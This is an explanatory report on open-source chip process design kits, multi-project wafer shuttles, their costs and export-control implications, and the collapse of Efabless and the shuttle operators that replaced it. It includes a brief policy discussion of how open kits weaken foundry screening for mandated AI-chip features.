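# Open-source process design kits and multi-project wafer shuttles as cheap access to custom silicon

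## How does someone without a factory get a chip made?

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wiring between them. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, and most organisations that design chips do not own one. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other organisations. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan; others include GlobalFoundries and the much smaller SkyWater, in Minnesota. To design for a foundry, an engineer needs its process design kit (PDK), the files that describe which devices a given manufacturing process can make and how those devices behave. For decades foundries shared these kits only under confidentiality agreements, and a first batch of chips cost far more than an individual could pay.

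Both barriers are now lower for some older processes. Since 2020 a few foundries have published PDKs under free licences, and anyone can download them. Shuttle operators collect designs from many customers and place one joint order with a foundry. The shared manufacturing run is called a multi-project wafer (MPW), or shuttle, and one customer's share of it, called a slot, costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. An American service called MOSIS was already arranging shared runs for universities in the 1980s, but customers can now combine them with a PDK that requires no signature.

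These manufacturing processes belong to generations called process nodes, which have labels such as 180 nm and 130 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser chips. The 130 nm generation dates from about 2001.

### From text to layout file

A digital chip starts as text in a hardware description language such as Verilog, in which the designer sets out which values the circuit stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. LibreLane's *Newcomers' Tutorial*, an introduction to a set of open-source chip design tools, uses a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers and is described in two short files. The circuit holds one number fixed, takes in the other one bit at a time, and builds up a 64-bit product by adding and shifting. A separate settings file has four entries, which give the design's name, its source files, its clock input and its clock period. The period is 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million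 ticks a second.

The designer first simulates the description to check that the circuit multiplies correctly. For a larger design, designers often also load the description onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire after purchase, and test it with real peripherals. In the next step, synthesis, a program translates the Verilog into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-drawn layouts for components such as inverters, NAND gates and flip-flops (a flip-flop stores one bit). The multiplier's netlist includes 64 inverters, 31 two-input NAND gates and 64 flip-flops.

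Engineers call the work up to this point the front end. It is slow compared with writing software. A line of hardware description typically yields only 5 to 20 gates, according to Krupp, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe*, whereas one line of Python can set off thousands of machine instructions.

The back end turns the netlist into a physical layout. Software sets the outline of the block and its power lines, places every cell, builds a branching network that brings the clock signal to all the flip-flops at nearly the same moment, and then routes the remaining wires through several layers of metal. For the multiplier, one command runs all these steps. The result is a layout file, usually in GDSII format, containing the shapes to print on each layer of the chip.

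Before anyone manufactures the layout, it has to pass a set of final checks, known as sign-off:

- Design rule checking compares the shapes with the foundry's geometric limits, such as the minimum gap between two pieces of metal. LibreLane runs two separate programs here, because each misses errors that the other catches.
- A layout-versus-schematic check works backwards from the shapes to a circuit and compares that circuit with the designer's netlist. It finds short circuits, broken connections and missing components.
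- Timing analysis asks whether signals arrive when the flip-flops need them, across a range of temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations. In the multiplier's worst case (a slow chip at 100 °C on low voltage) signals still arrive with about 16 nanoseconds to spare.
- An antenna check looks for long wires that could collect charge during manufacture and damage the transistors they connect to.

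A design can pass all of these checks and still be useless. According to LibreLane's documentation, timing analysis doesn't show whether a circuit performs the right function. The other checks don't show this either, only that a foundry can make the layout and that it matches the designer's circuit.

Much larger designs follow the same steps but take more work. At the Technical University of Denmark, twenty students in six groups spent the spring of 2026 on a single 10 mm² chip with several processors, a ray-tracing accelerator and 11 memory blocks. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl et al., 2026) describes how the students laid out individual blocks first, then the subsystems containing them, then the whole chip. Each group had to stop changing its block's connections before the next level could go ahead. The students then placed the design inside a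 harness, a fixed block from the shuttle operator that contains a small control processor and the connections to the outside world. They sent the chip for manufacture in May.

### What the foundry's kit contributes

Almost nothing in the back end works without the PDK. It provides the design rules, in a form that checking programs can read, and the models that predict how a transistor will behave when it is hot or when the factory has made it slightly too thin. A kit normally also comes with libraries of standard cells, circuits that connect the chip to its pins, and often memory blocks. Without a PDK, a designer with excellent software can produce a netlist but cannot know what shapes to draw.

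Foundries kept the kits confidential for two main reasons. The first is that exact design rules show how finely a factory can work, which rivals would like to know, especially for the newest processes. MOSIS got round this for a time with a partly open kit whose rules were deliberately loose to hide the real limits, but users still had to sign an agreement to get the device models. The second reason is the overhead of supporting every design program that customers use, which makes it convenient for a foundry to deal with a few large software vendors and their proprietary formats.

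Edwards argues in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* that the competitive argument for secrecy is weak on older processes. The machinery largely determines the rules, so a competitor could work them out anyway, while tracking agreements and supporting customers keeps costing money. Edwards had a stake in the argument as an executive at Efabless, the shuttle operator that handled designs for SkyWater's open process. But SkyWater did publish its 130 nm kit, which suggests that at least one foundry found the reasoning sound.

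Designers who signed the agreements could not publish a finished layout or send a design program's author an example that had crashed it. Krupp and O'Connor list further conditions in their account of European universities. Export controls can exclude students because of their nationality or visa status. Foundries may ask for completed chips on several earlier generations before they release a recent kit, and some want a fixed project description with funding already secured. Some kits must stay on isolated computers in a secure room.

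A foundry that releases its kit only under contract also knows who is designing for its process before the work begins. With an open kit, the foundry or shuttle operator may first hear of a design when the finished layout arrives.

### From layout file to chip in hand

Handing over the finished design is called tapeout, after the magnetic tape that once carried the data. On a shared run, the customer sends the file to the shuttle operator. *Custom Silicon at 7 Dollars* (Abhishek, 2025) describes how the work is divided at wafer.space, a Singapore-based operator that uses GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. The customer designs the chip. The operator checks that the foundry can manufacture it and combines it with the other customers' designs. GlobalFoundries makes the wafers, and the operator then arranges cutting and shipping through partner firms. wafer.space does not help with the design or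 test the finished chips.

The foundry, or a specialist firm working for it, turns the combined layout into a set of photomasks, which act as stencils for light. The foundry coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive film, projects the first mask's pattern onto it, and etches away or deposits material where the pattern allows. It repeats this process with each remaining mask to build up the chip in layers. The most advanced chips need more than 60 layers, while older processes need fewer. Because the foundry prints the combined pattern repeatedly across each wafer, every customer on the run gets many copies of their chip.

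This takes months. wafer.space sent its first run to GlobalFoundries after a deadline in early December 2025 and planned to have the wafers back by the end of February. They spent 12 weeks at the foundry, and Ansell (2026) announced their return on 28 May in *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*. Tim Ansell, who founded wafer.space, previously worked at Google on the release of the SkyWater kit.

A saw then cuts each wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. A bare die is fragile and its contacts are too small to solder by hand, so most customers need some kind of packaging. A conventional packaging house seals the die in a case with metal pins, often for around $7 a chip and with a wait of about three months. It is cheaper to glue the die straight onto a circuit board, connect it with fine wires and cover it with a blob of epoxy. Ansell puts that at under $2 a chip and says it sometimes takes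 three days. The designer then tests the chip, usually starting with power, clock and reset.

### Dividing the bill

Masks are the reason that a handful of chips costs so much. Every distinct design needs its own set, and the set costs the same whether the factory prints ten chips with it or ten million. If M is the price of the masks, W the price of processing one wafer, n the number of wafers and d the number of usable dies on each, then

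cost per die = (M + nW) / (nd)

In a teaching example from the University of Cambridge, a set of 45 nm masks, the stencils used to make a chip, costs $3 million, and each wafer costs $5,000. A customer who wants a single wafer therefore pays $3,005,000, nearly all of it for masks. The customer would have to order 600 wafers for the wafers to cost as much as the masks.

Real prices are hard to establish. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, from SemiAnalysis, uses 2022 figures and puts mask sets between 90 nm and 45 nm at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the Cambridge number may be several times too high for that generation, or just older. It gives more than $1 million at 28 nm, over $10 million at 7 nm and nearly $40 million at 3 nm. Mask sets clearly cost more on newer processes, which explains why cheap shared runs cluster on old ones, where there is a much smaller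 bill to split.

A shared run puts many customers' designs on one set of masks. If the customers take equal shares, they split the total price of the masks and wafers equally. *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*, the catalogue of the long-established European programme Europractice, says that sharing cuts the price of a prototype run to 10% or even 5% of the full amount, which matches an equal split among 10 to 20 customers.

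According to the notes to The Amp Hour's September 2025 podcast *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell*, a SkyWater run cost Efabless, which closed that year, $200,000 to $300,000. Efabless divided this by 40 to set a price of roughly $10,000 a slot, although the division gives only $5,000 to $7,500. The notes don't explain the difference, but packaging, staff and the risk of unsold slots are likely reasons. *Wildcat* (2025), which presents a family of small teaching processors, also reports a price of about $10,000 at Efabless, for 10 mm² of usable area.

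Tiny Tapeout, a project aimed at beginners, divides the slot again, so customers share the die as well as the wafer. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (Krupp, Venn and Wehn, 2026) calls this a multi-project die. Each chip holds hundreds of small designs, and every buyer receives a chip containing all of them. A built-in switch connects one design at a time to the pins. The standard plot, or tile, measures about 160 by 100 micrometres and holds roughly 1,000 logic gates, according to an estimate in Tiny Tapeout's *FAQ*.

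A design typically costs about $300, according to The Amp Hour's notes. For a rough comparison, Tiny Tapeout's *350 tiles total!* (2023) reports that 143 projects went into one submission to an Efabless shuttle. If that submission took up one $10,000 slot, each project's share of the silicon cost about $70. The rest of the $300 presumably pays for the circuit board that comes with the chip, assembly, testing, postage, and empty space, since 115 of the 350 tiles on that run went unsold.

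| Level | Cost to divide | Shares | Result of the division | Price to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWater run, split by Efabless | $200,000–300,000 | 40 | $5,000–7,500 | about $10,000 |
| One slot, split by Tiny Tapeout | about $10,000 | 143 (2023 run) | about $70 | about $300 |

Sharing a run does not reduce the cost of design. In the Cambridge example, engineers' pay comes to $5.25 million, mostly for software, which is well above the cost of the masks. A company still bears this expense, though a hobbyist working unpaid with free tools avoids it. Shared runs also have fixed deadlines and plot sizes, and the number of chips per order varies widely. A Tiny Tapeout order includes one chip, while wafer.space's first run offered 1,000 dies for $7,000.

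### Mandated features

The subject matters for AI safety because some proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on a law or rule requiring certain chips to contain a particular function, or mandated feature. This might be a proof checker (circuitry that blocks any program without a valid proof that it meets a safety condition), a location check or a usage limit. Such a rule relies on manufacturers to reject designs that lack the feature. That is easier to count on when a few large foundries deal with a few large customers under contract than when a person can download a kit, design a chip and order it through an intermediary for a few thousand dollars. However, the processes available this way are many generations behind those used to make today's AI chips.

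## Which process design kits are open, and what does opening one release?

By late 2026, five chip manufacturers had published a kit for a process they run.

| Kit | Foundry | Process | Published | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKY130 | SkyWater, United States | 130 nm | 2020 | Preview; in regular use on shuttles |
| GF180MCU | GlobalFoundries, United States | 180 nm | 2022 | In regular use on shuttles |
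| SG13G2 | IHP, Germany | 130 nm | about 2023 | Preview; in use on shuttles |
| ICsprout 55 | ICsprout, China | 55 nm | October 2025 | Preview; test chips only |
| TR-1um | Tokai Rika, Japan | 1 µm (1,000 nm) | October 2025 | First shuttle programme in 2026 |

### Inside SKY130

Cypress Semiconductor developed SKY130, a hybrid of 180 nm and 130 nm technology, and SkyWater took over the process when it split from Cypress in 2017. According to SkyWater's *SKY’s the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK*, the foundry licensed the technology to Google, which released the kit. Edwards recalls that this took nearly a year of negotiations. Anyone can download the files from GitHub without signing anything. SkyWater (2020) counted more than 1,700 downloads in two weeks that November. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and redistribute the files, even commercially, if they keep the copyright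 notices and mark their changes.

SkyWater published the exact limits in its design rules, whereas MOSIS loosened its rules before sharing them. The device models are equations fitted to real transistors, which a simulator uses to calculate the current at a given voltage. They cover typical transistors as well as the slowest and fastest that the factory may produce. Google and SkyWater's *SkyWater Open Source PDK*, the project's main page, lists 1.8-volt transistors for the inside of the chip, 5-volt ones for its connections, and flash memory cells, among other devices.

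SkyWater also supplies seven libraries of standard cells, which trade size against speed and power. In the high-density library, a two-input NAND gate measures 1.38 by 2.72 micrometres, or about 3.75 square micrometres, so about 266,000 would fit in a square millimetre if packed edge to edge. Wires also take up space, and *SkyWater Foundry Provided Standard Cell Libraries* lists a density of 160,000 gates or more per square millimetre after automated routing. A related library fits only 120,000 but leaks roughly a tenth as much current.

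A memory block repeats one tiny cell thousands of times, so foundries have separate rules that let designers draw that cell more tightly than ordinary circuits. SkyWater also published these rules, in what it calls build space libraries. A free program called OpenRAM can generate memory blocks for SkyWater's process. Another library holds the input and output circuits.

The kit also has to work with the software that checks chip layouts. SkyWater's *PDK Contents* has sections on rule checking and layout comparison for two free programs, Magic and KLayout, and for Calibre, the commercial standard. Edwards complained in 2020 that a Calibre rule file is a list of database operations, which is hard to read and poorly suited to Magic, because Magic stores layouts very differently. Developers of free tools therefore have to rewrite the rules, and their version may not match the original perfectly.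 Linux Pro Magazine's 2026 overview, *Changing the Chip Industry*, reports that foundries still require a final check with a proprietary program before manufacturing.

SkyWater's official documentation is still labeled "experimental preview". Companies have made many commercial chips on the underlying process, but neither Google nor SkyWater promises that the published files are good enough for production. People use them anyway. For example, Tiny Tapeout (2026) sent a batch of designs to a SKY130 shuttle in May.

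### What SkyWater kept back

A kit describes the finished structures on a chip but leaves out the process recipe, which is the sequence of steps, temperatures, gases and exposure times the factory uses to make those structures. A designer can look up how thick a metal layer is and how close together two wires may run, but not how to deposit the metal or etch the gap.

Gürkaynak (2024) goes further in *Are open source digital design flows ready for mainstream?*, arguing that even the contents of a kit were never much of a secret. Many design rules are obvious or follow from public material. A hobbyist with the right equipment can strip a chip layer by layer and measure it, and a customer can order some transistors and test them. Gürkaynak works at the chip design centre of ETH Zürich, a Swiss university that wants more open kits, and so has a stake in this argument. Edwards holds the same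 view of older processes.

Because a kit omits the recipe, it is of little use without the factory behind it. Another company's 130 nm line has different layers, voltages and limits, so it can't manufacture a SKY130 layout unchanged. Anyone designing with the kit depends on SkyWater continuing to run the process and accept orders. The company's ownership may also change. According to lecture slides from Tampere University, the quantum computing firm IonQ announced in January 2026 that it was buying SkyWater for about $1.8 billion.

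Designers can move a circuit to a different foundry by redrawing it. Software does most of this for digital circuits, because the same Verilog can go through the tools with another kit. Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, have usually needed redrawing by hand. *ReLay* (2026) presents a system that converts an analogue layout into a program that names the kit on one line. Changing that line and rerunning the program produces a layout for another process. The project's benchmark contains 1,050 human-drawn layouts from the SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and IHP kits. Each layout can yield up to two more versions that pass the other foundries' published checks. Designers refused by one foundry therefore do not always have to start from nothing at another.

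### GlobalFoundries and IHP

Google (2022) announced the GlobalFoundries kit, GF180MCU, on 3 August, again under the Apache 2.0 licence. The process is for microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and gadgets. Gürkaynak describes it as a 500 nm high-voltage version of the company's 180 nm node, which suggests its transistors are larger than the name implies. The GF180MCU PDK's *Manufacturing* page lists three ways to order chips: wafer.space, Tiny Tapeout and GlobalFoundries' own shared runs. In 2026 Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* confirmed that its first design back from wafer.space worked.

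IHP, a German research institute with a pilot production line, publishes its *130nm BiCMOS Open Source PDK* under the same Apache licence, with a 2023 copyright date. Its main process, SG13G2, combines ordinary transistors with a very fast type, the heterojunction bipolar transistor, which suits radio and radar circuits. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) reports that the fast transistors work at frequencies up to about 350 GHz. The kit offers less for digital design than SkyWater's. It has 78 standard cells, compared with nearly 750 in the largest SKY130 library, and only a few fixed-size memory blocks. IHP (2025) included a memory generator in its roadmap. The institute also publishes raw transistor measurements, so users can check the models against them.

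SG13CMOS is IHP's SG13G2 process without the fast transistors, and it costs less. By March 2026, designers could choose between SG13G2 and a variant called SG13CMOS5L (IHP, 2026). Like SkyWater, IHP labels its kit an experimental preview, in nearly the same words.

The institute has since released an open kit for assembling several finished dies on a shared base that connects them. The Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* reports that the researchers found no comparable open kit with a route to manufacture. Such a kit could eventually let designers build systems larger than one die, though it does not make the transistors smaller.

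### The 90 nm kit

SkyWater had also planned to open a newer 90 nm process, SKY90-FD, which came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It puts a thin insulating layer under the transistors, which reduces leakage and makes them faster. On 28 July 2022, SkyWater (2022) announced $15 million from the US Department of Defense for open-source design on SKY90-FD. The same day, Google (2022) promised an Apache 2.0 release "later this year", followed by shuttle runs.

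The SKY90-FD kit seems never to have come out. Gürkaynak counted three open kits in 2024, and it was not among them. *ReLay*, which aimed in November 2026 to cover as much of the field as possible, uses the same three. That list isn't exhaustive, since it also omits the Chinese and Japanese kits. Linux Pro Magazine mentions 90 nm as a node where open chip design is active, but names no kit for it. Still, a published American 90 nm kit would have been the most advanced open kit in the world for three years, and all these writers are unlikely to have missed it.

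### China, Japan and the most advanced open node

In his 2024 talk, Gürkaynak called for an open kit between 65 nm and 28 nm and said it would change the field. ICsprout, a foundry that the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University set up in 2021, published one, at 55 nm, in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license. The ECOS Team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences helps maintain it.

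The kit is for a real factory's process, and the Free Silicon Foundation (F-Si, 2025) reported that a first test chip had gone to manufacture in June 2025. But ICsprout forbids commercial mass production and expects to support only small test batches for teaching and research in the foreseeable future. At publication, the kit had not passed full silicon testing, and the company had tentatively planned the first shuttle for December 2025.

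ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025) adds that the first version contained standard cells and input/output cells without their GDSII layouts. Designers got only simplified outlines, which are enough for placing cells and connecting wires. Somebody with access to the missing shapes would have to insert them to complete the layout, so a designer using that version would probably have needed to work with ICsprout or its partners to get a manufacturable file.

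Japan's kit is for a much older generation of process technology. *OpenSUSI Open Source Ecosystem in Japan* (Okamura, 2026) reports that OpenSUSI, a non-profit founded in April 2024, published design data for a 1 µm process at Tokai Rika. It also announces a shuttle programme for 2026 and a scheme to train people to turn a hardware description into a finished chip. In a May 2025 letter, OpenSUSI (2025) said it was negotiating with two Japanese factories, one of them running processes around 130 nm, but only the 1 µm kit appears to have followed so far.

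The most advanced open kit backed by a factory is ICsprout's, at 55 nm. Among open kits with several years of public shuttle runs, the most advanced node is still 130 nm. Leading-edge processes are at 3 nm and below.

Some free kits are for much smaller processes, but no one can manufacture chips with them. Arizona State University and ARM Research developed ASAP7, a 7 nm kit, and released it in 2021 with US defence research money. SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs* warns that it is only an academic aid and that the resulting designs are not manufacturable. It is less clear whether OpenRPDK28, a 28 nm kit from RIOS Laboratory, can be used for manufacturing. Its description on the software index Ecosyste.ms mentions sending designs to a foundry, but there is no good evidence that any foundry accepts them.

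### The free design tools

An open kit doesn't require open tools, and Gürkaynak points out that a foundry receives a layout file and does not much care how the customer made it. But commercial chip design software is expensive, and a set of free programs now covers the whole route from Verilog to layout:

- Yosys does synthesis, with help from a program called ABC that simplifies the logic.
- OpenROAD does the physical layout, from placing the cells to routing the wires, and estimates the timing.
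- Magic and KLayout display and edit layouts, and they also check them against the design rules. Magic can work backwards from the shapes to the circuit.
- Netgen compares that circuit with the designer's netlist.
- LibreLane runs the other programs in the right order. It is the successor to OpenLane, which Efabless released in 2020.

Small designs now need little manual work in the back end. A student team at the University of Toronto wrote a tiny processor with 64 bytes of memory and tested it on an FPGA. According to IEEE UofT ASIC's *SimProc*, the remaining steps were almost entirely automatic, apart from adjusting settings until the design fitted its allotted area and met its timing requirements.

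Open tools and cells still have gaps when used for larger chips. Gürkaynak's colleagues designed Basilisk, a 34 mm² processor chip on IHP's process with about a million logic gates, using what he calls an "almost completely open" set of tools. They used commercial programs for rule checking, layout comparison and one kind of simulation, and did not use the open versions of the input/output cells.

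Confidential kits had held these tools back for years, because a developer who made a free program work with a foundry's secret files could not publish the fix. Edwards, who maintains Netgen, reports that soon after SKY130 came out, users found that Netgen was taking hours to compare some layouts. Because the kit was open, they could share the designs that caused the trouble, and by the next day the job took a few minutes.

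Open-source design tools also work with newer processes. Slides from AIST (2024), a Japanese research institute, list proprietary kits that OpenROAD supports, including TSMC's at 65 nm, Intel's at 16 nm and GlobalFoundries' at 12 nm. Linux Pro Magazine reports that OpenROAD has been used to make commercial chips down to 12 nm. Individual designers are therefore limited to older processes by a shortage of open kits rather than of free software.

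### What opening changes for screening

Customers must identify themselves to get a confidential kit before they can start on a layout. Export controls can also apply to design work that uses the kit. Michigan State University's *Process Design Kit (PDK)* tells staff who use kits from TSMC, Samsung, Intel and others to ask the manufacturer how US export rules classify each kit. Many fall under EAR99, a low-level category that the university does not actively manage. A few fall under 3E001 or 3E991, which are more tightly controlled, and the university may then have to restrict who can use them. Foreign staff and students should not use a kit until the classification arrives, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export, and may need a licence.

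Publishing a kit removes most of this. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, do not apply to unclassified technology that is already public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), technology can be made public by "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". A student of any nationality can therefore work with SKY130 without waiting for the university's export office to classify the kit.

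The current rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, makes exceptions in two paragraphs. According to BIS, one covers certain encryption software, and the other covers files that are ready to load into a machine to make a firearm or its main parts. Neither mentions process design kits or chip layouts. The firearm exception suggests that the US government could bring some published chip files back under control, but that would come too late for copies people have already downloaded.

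The exemption for a published kit does not automatically extend to a private design made with it. Michigan State's guide requires staff to have a finished design classified before they send it to a foundry abroad, and to check the recipient against lists of restricted parties. The finished chip needs its own classification when it comes back. A hobbyist sending a file to wafer.space in Singapore probably has no office to handle this, as a university does, and may not know that classification is an issue.

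With an open kit, a designer can lay out, check and revise a complete chip privately. No one has to ask for the designer's name until they order the chip from a shuttle operator or foundry. The foundry can no longer withhold the kit, so it can only refuse to make the chip.

This weakens the screening of customers more than the screening of designs. The confidentiality agreement identified the customer, which helped in spotting a suspicious buyer early or turning away one with no track record. But it was signed before the layout existed, so it did not reveal what the customer would draw and would have been little help in detecting a missing safety feature. A designer could also always write and simulate the Verilog without any kit.

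If SkyWater refuses to make a SKY130 layout, the designer still has to redesign it completely for another process. But the number of alternatives is growing, and they are in different countries. ICsprout says one reason for its kit is to let local users avoid "the influence of overseas open-source tapeout policies". A Chinese designer can download the kit for free and get a finished test chip without ordering from an American or European company.

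## How did free chip runs begin, and what happened when Efabless closed?

On 30 June 2020 Tim Ansell, then at Google, presented the SkyWater kit in an online talk for the Free and Open Source Silicon (FOSSi) Foundation, which supports open chip design. The kit was free, but manufacturing a design still cost at least a couple of thousand dollars, which Google offered to pay. Wagner (2020) reported in *Produce your own physical chips. For free. In the Open* that the first free run was due that November and several more would follow in 2021. Any open-source design qualified, with "no further strings attached".

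### Google's free runs

Google paid, SkyWater made the wafers, and Efabless, a start-up in San Jose, California, collected and checked the designs. Efabless also supplied a standard harness and the OpenLane design tools. It began taking submissions in November 2020. SkyWater said at the time that Efabless would check each project's licence and file integrity, run the design rule checks, and then assemble the run. There were 40 slots, and any designs left over would wait for the next run.

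The free runs received more designs than they could hold, and selection came to depend partly on chance. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* calls the runs "lottery shuttles". *Announcing Google Sponsored Shuttles for GF180MCU* sets out the rules for the GlobalFoundries runs that Google added in 2022. Each project had to publish its source files under an open-source licence, be reproducible by others from those files and the kit, pass the precheck and meet the deadline. The organisers chose 40 projects, and early submissions got extra chances of selection.

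The reproducibility rule made these chips unusually easy to inspect. Anyone could download a project's source, rebuild the layout and look for a particular circuit without asking the designer or the foundry for anything.

By November 2023 Google had paid for eight SKY130 runs and a test run on GF180MCU. Google's *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation’s CHIPS Alliance* (2023) reports 360 designs, out of more than 600 submissions from 19 countries. Nine runs of 40 slots also come to 360, so Google may have counted slots rather than finished chips. The Amp Hour reports that each SkyWater run cost $200,000 to $300,000, which would put the eight SKY130 runs at $1.6 million to $2.4 million.

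Google ended the programme in the same announcement. It opened one more GF180MCU run, with a deadline of 11 December 2023, and planned to hand both kits afterwards to the CHIPS Alliance, an open hardware group within the Linux Foundation. Google called the programme a success and gave no direct reason for stopping. But it hoped that broader governance would allow larger runs with several sponsors, which suggests that it no longer wanted to pay for everything alone.

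Google told designers that they could still get chips cheaply from two paid services, Efabless's chipIgnite and Tiny Tapeout. But Tiny Tapeout bought its manufacturing from chipIgnite, so both services depended on one start-up, Efabless.

### The paid service

Efabless had launched a paid service, chipIgnite, in May 2021, alongside the free runs. Prices started at $9,750 per project (SkyWater, 2021), which included five evaluation boards and either 100 chips in ordinary packages or 300 in packages barely larger than the die. Customers could also order 1,000 chips in the smaller packages at $20 each, enough for an early product. The first run was mainly for university courses, including one at Stanford.

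Paying chipIgnite customers had a guaranteed place and could keep their designs private. That privacy matters for screening because outsiders could examine any design on a Google run, while the only people outside a chipIgnite customer's team who necessarily handled the layout were at Efabless, SkyWater and their suppliers.

Matt Venn's Tiny Tapeout put its first 152 designs on one of Google's free runs in 2022. Its second through ninth runs used Efabless's chipIgnite, apart from experiments at IHP. "We wouldn't exist without their support," the team wrote in Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down*.

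The dependence was mostly about price. In a customer FAQ, Tiny Tapeout (2025) estimated that it would need about 50 times its current volume to get the old price again. It did not show the calculation, but 50 is close to the 40 slots on a run, and a customer who goes to SkyWater alone has to pay for the whole run. Tiny Tapeout also called the old Efabless runs "subsidized" without identifying who bore the cost. It may have meant that Efabless charged it less than the list price.

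Slow delivery added to the risk. Tiny Tapeout's sixth run closed in April 2024, and its boards shipped to customers in December. By then the project had closed three more SkyWater runs and opened another. So at any time, hundreds of people had ordered chips that Efabless had yet to deliver.

### The closure

Around the beginning of March 2025, Efabless announced on its website that it had shut down "until further notice" because of "funding challenges". Less than a month earlier, Michael Wishart of Efabless had promised "a bright future" for the company and cited 50 academic institutions as users and 80 commercial designs since its founding. Halfacree reports both statements in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*.

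Accounts of why Efabless closed differ a little. According to Tiny Tapeout, the company had expected to complete a funding round, which then fell through. Halfacree's sources suggested that a grant had not arrived. The Amp Hour's notes describe Efabless as a venture-backed start-up that closed because of "investor disagreements". These accounts could all be true, and in each, the company could not continue without outside money.

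Rough arithmetic shows why Efabless might have needed that money. A full run of 40 slots at $9,750 brings in $390,000. After paying for the run, Efabless would have had $90,000 to $190,000 left for packaging, evaluation boards, software and salaries. A half-full run brings in $195,000, less than the lowest estimate of the run's cost. Wishart's 80 commercial designs would have earned $780,000 over several years at the chipIgnite price. Universities paid too, and some customers bought extra chips, so actual income was higher. Still, a company that employed engineers would have needed to fill several runs a year at full price to survive on this income.

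### Three unfinished runs

The closure caught three Tiny Tapeout runs at different stages.

| Run | Submissions | Designs | State when Efabless closed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT08 | Closed 6 September 2024 | 135 | Awaiting packaging | 200 chips delivered by late September 2025 |
| TT09 | Closed 10 November 2024 | 369 | In SkyWater's factory | Original wafers probably never finished |
| TT10 | Opened 11 November 2024 | No final count | Still open | Cancelled |

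TT08's customers were due to receive their boards from May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear*. After what Tiny Tapeout called "a long period of uncertainty", a new company, ChipFoundry, acquired the chips. By 29 September, Tiny Tapeout had received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies, each containing all 135 designs. In November the team mounted the bare dies on circuit boards and found that the silicon worked. One design draws fractals on a screen in real time (Tiny Tapeout, 2025). The project later offered TT08 boards for sale at €250.

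TT09, the largest run Tiny Tapeout had closed up to then, was in a worse position because SkyWater had only begun making its wafers. In September 2025 Tiny Tapeout still thought SkyWater was unlikely to finish them. TT10 had not reached the factory.

Tiny Tapeout first promised refunds if it could not ship the chips. It then looked for other factories that could make the designs, and IHP was the quickest. A special run for the stranded projects opened on 12 March 2025 and closed 16 days later with 547 designs, more than TT08 and TT09 combined. The designs needed new layouts for IHP's process, so the run accepted only circuits written in Verilog, not analogue or hand-drawn ones. Tiny Tapeout had already completed two experimental runs at IHP, which helped. A Swiss programme, SwissChips, had paid to adapt Tiny Tapeout's system to IHP's kit.

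The German research ministry paid for the manufacturing, with conditions. IHP kept ownership of the chips and lent them for up to two years, and Tiny Tapeout could ship them only to addresses in the EU and Switzerland. Borrowers could not sell the chips or use them commercially, according to Halfacree in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs*. Tiny Tapeout planned a remote laboratory for customers elsewhere. Tiny Tapeout (2026) announced that the packaged chips were ready in February 2026, almost a year after the run closed.

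Cadence, a large vendor of commercial chip design software, offered a second way to get the designs made by arranging its own SKY130 shuttle with SkyWater. Tiny Tapeout sent Cadence designs in June 2025, resubmitting TT09 as a chip of its own and combining the TT10 projects and most of those from TT08 on another. The designs did not need converting because the shuttle used the original process. Cadence supplied only 40 unpackaged dies for each slot, too few to give everyone a chip, so Tiny Tapeout offered to test the designs for its customers.

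Customers could also claim the same amount of space, and the same number of boards, on a later public run at the old prices. Anyone who had prepaid for a TT09 or TT10 board could choose between a borrowed IHP board and one from a later SkyWater run. Tiny Tapeout could ship the SkyWater board anywhere in the world. Nobody had to pay extra, but as of late 2025, delivery of that SkyWater run was scheduled for June 2026, 19 months after TT09 closed.

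### New operators

Jeff DiCorpo, formerly of Efabless, and Mohamed Kassem, its co-founder and former chief technology officer, started ChipFoundry to bring back SKY130 runs. According to Tiny Tapeout, ChipFoundry would go ahead with a run only if customers had filled at least half the slots two months before the submission deadline. Otherwise, it would move the run to the next date. The first run, set for September 2025, met this condition early. Tiny Tapeout's *ChipFoundry Sky130 Shuttle Confirmed* reports that by about late June the company had enough commitments to pay the foundry and other suppliers.

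Efabless had put its assets up for sale. On 3 September ChipFoundry (2025) announced that it had bought Efabless's intellectual property and technology, including 15 patents and three pending applications. ChipFoundry had committed to its first run by then, so the purchase probably made the restart easier, but the restart does not seem to have depended on it.

Ansell, who had left Google, founded wafer.space to offer runs on GlobalFoundries' process. He opened the first run to orders on 2 October with *We're live!* (Ansell, 2025), in which he wrote that Efabless's closure had left people "without a clear path to fabrication". He told Abhishek that, "unlike eFabless", he was taking no outside investment. He planned at least a few runs to build up demand, but said he could not continue unless enough customers bought slots.

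Both new companies therefore sought commitments from customers before sending a run to the foundry. This makes an operator less likely to close if a funding round fails. Weak demand is still a risk, and customers bear more of it, because a run that sells badly may be delayed or cancelled.

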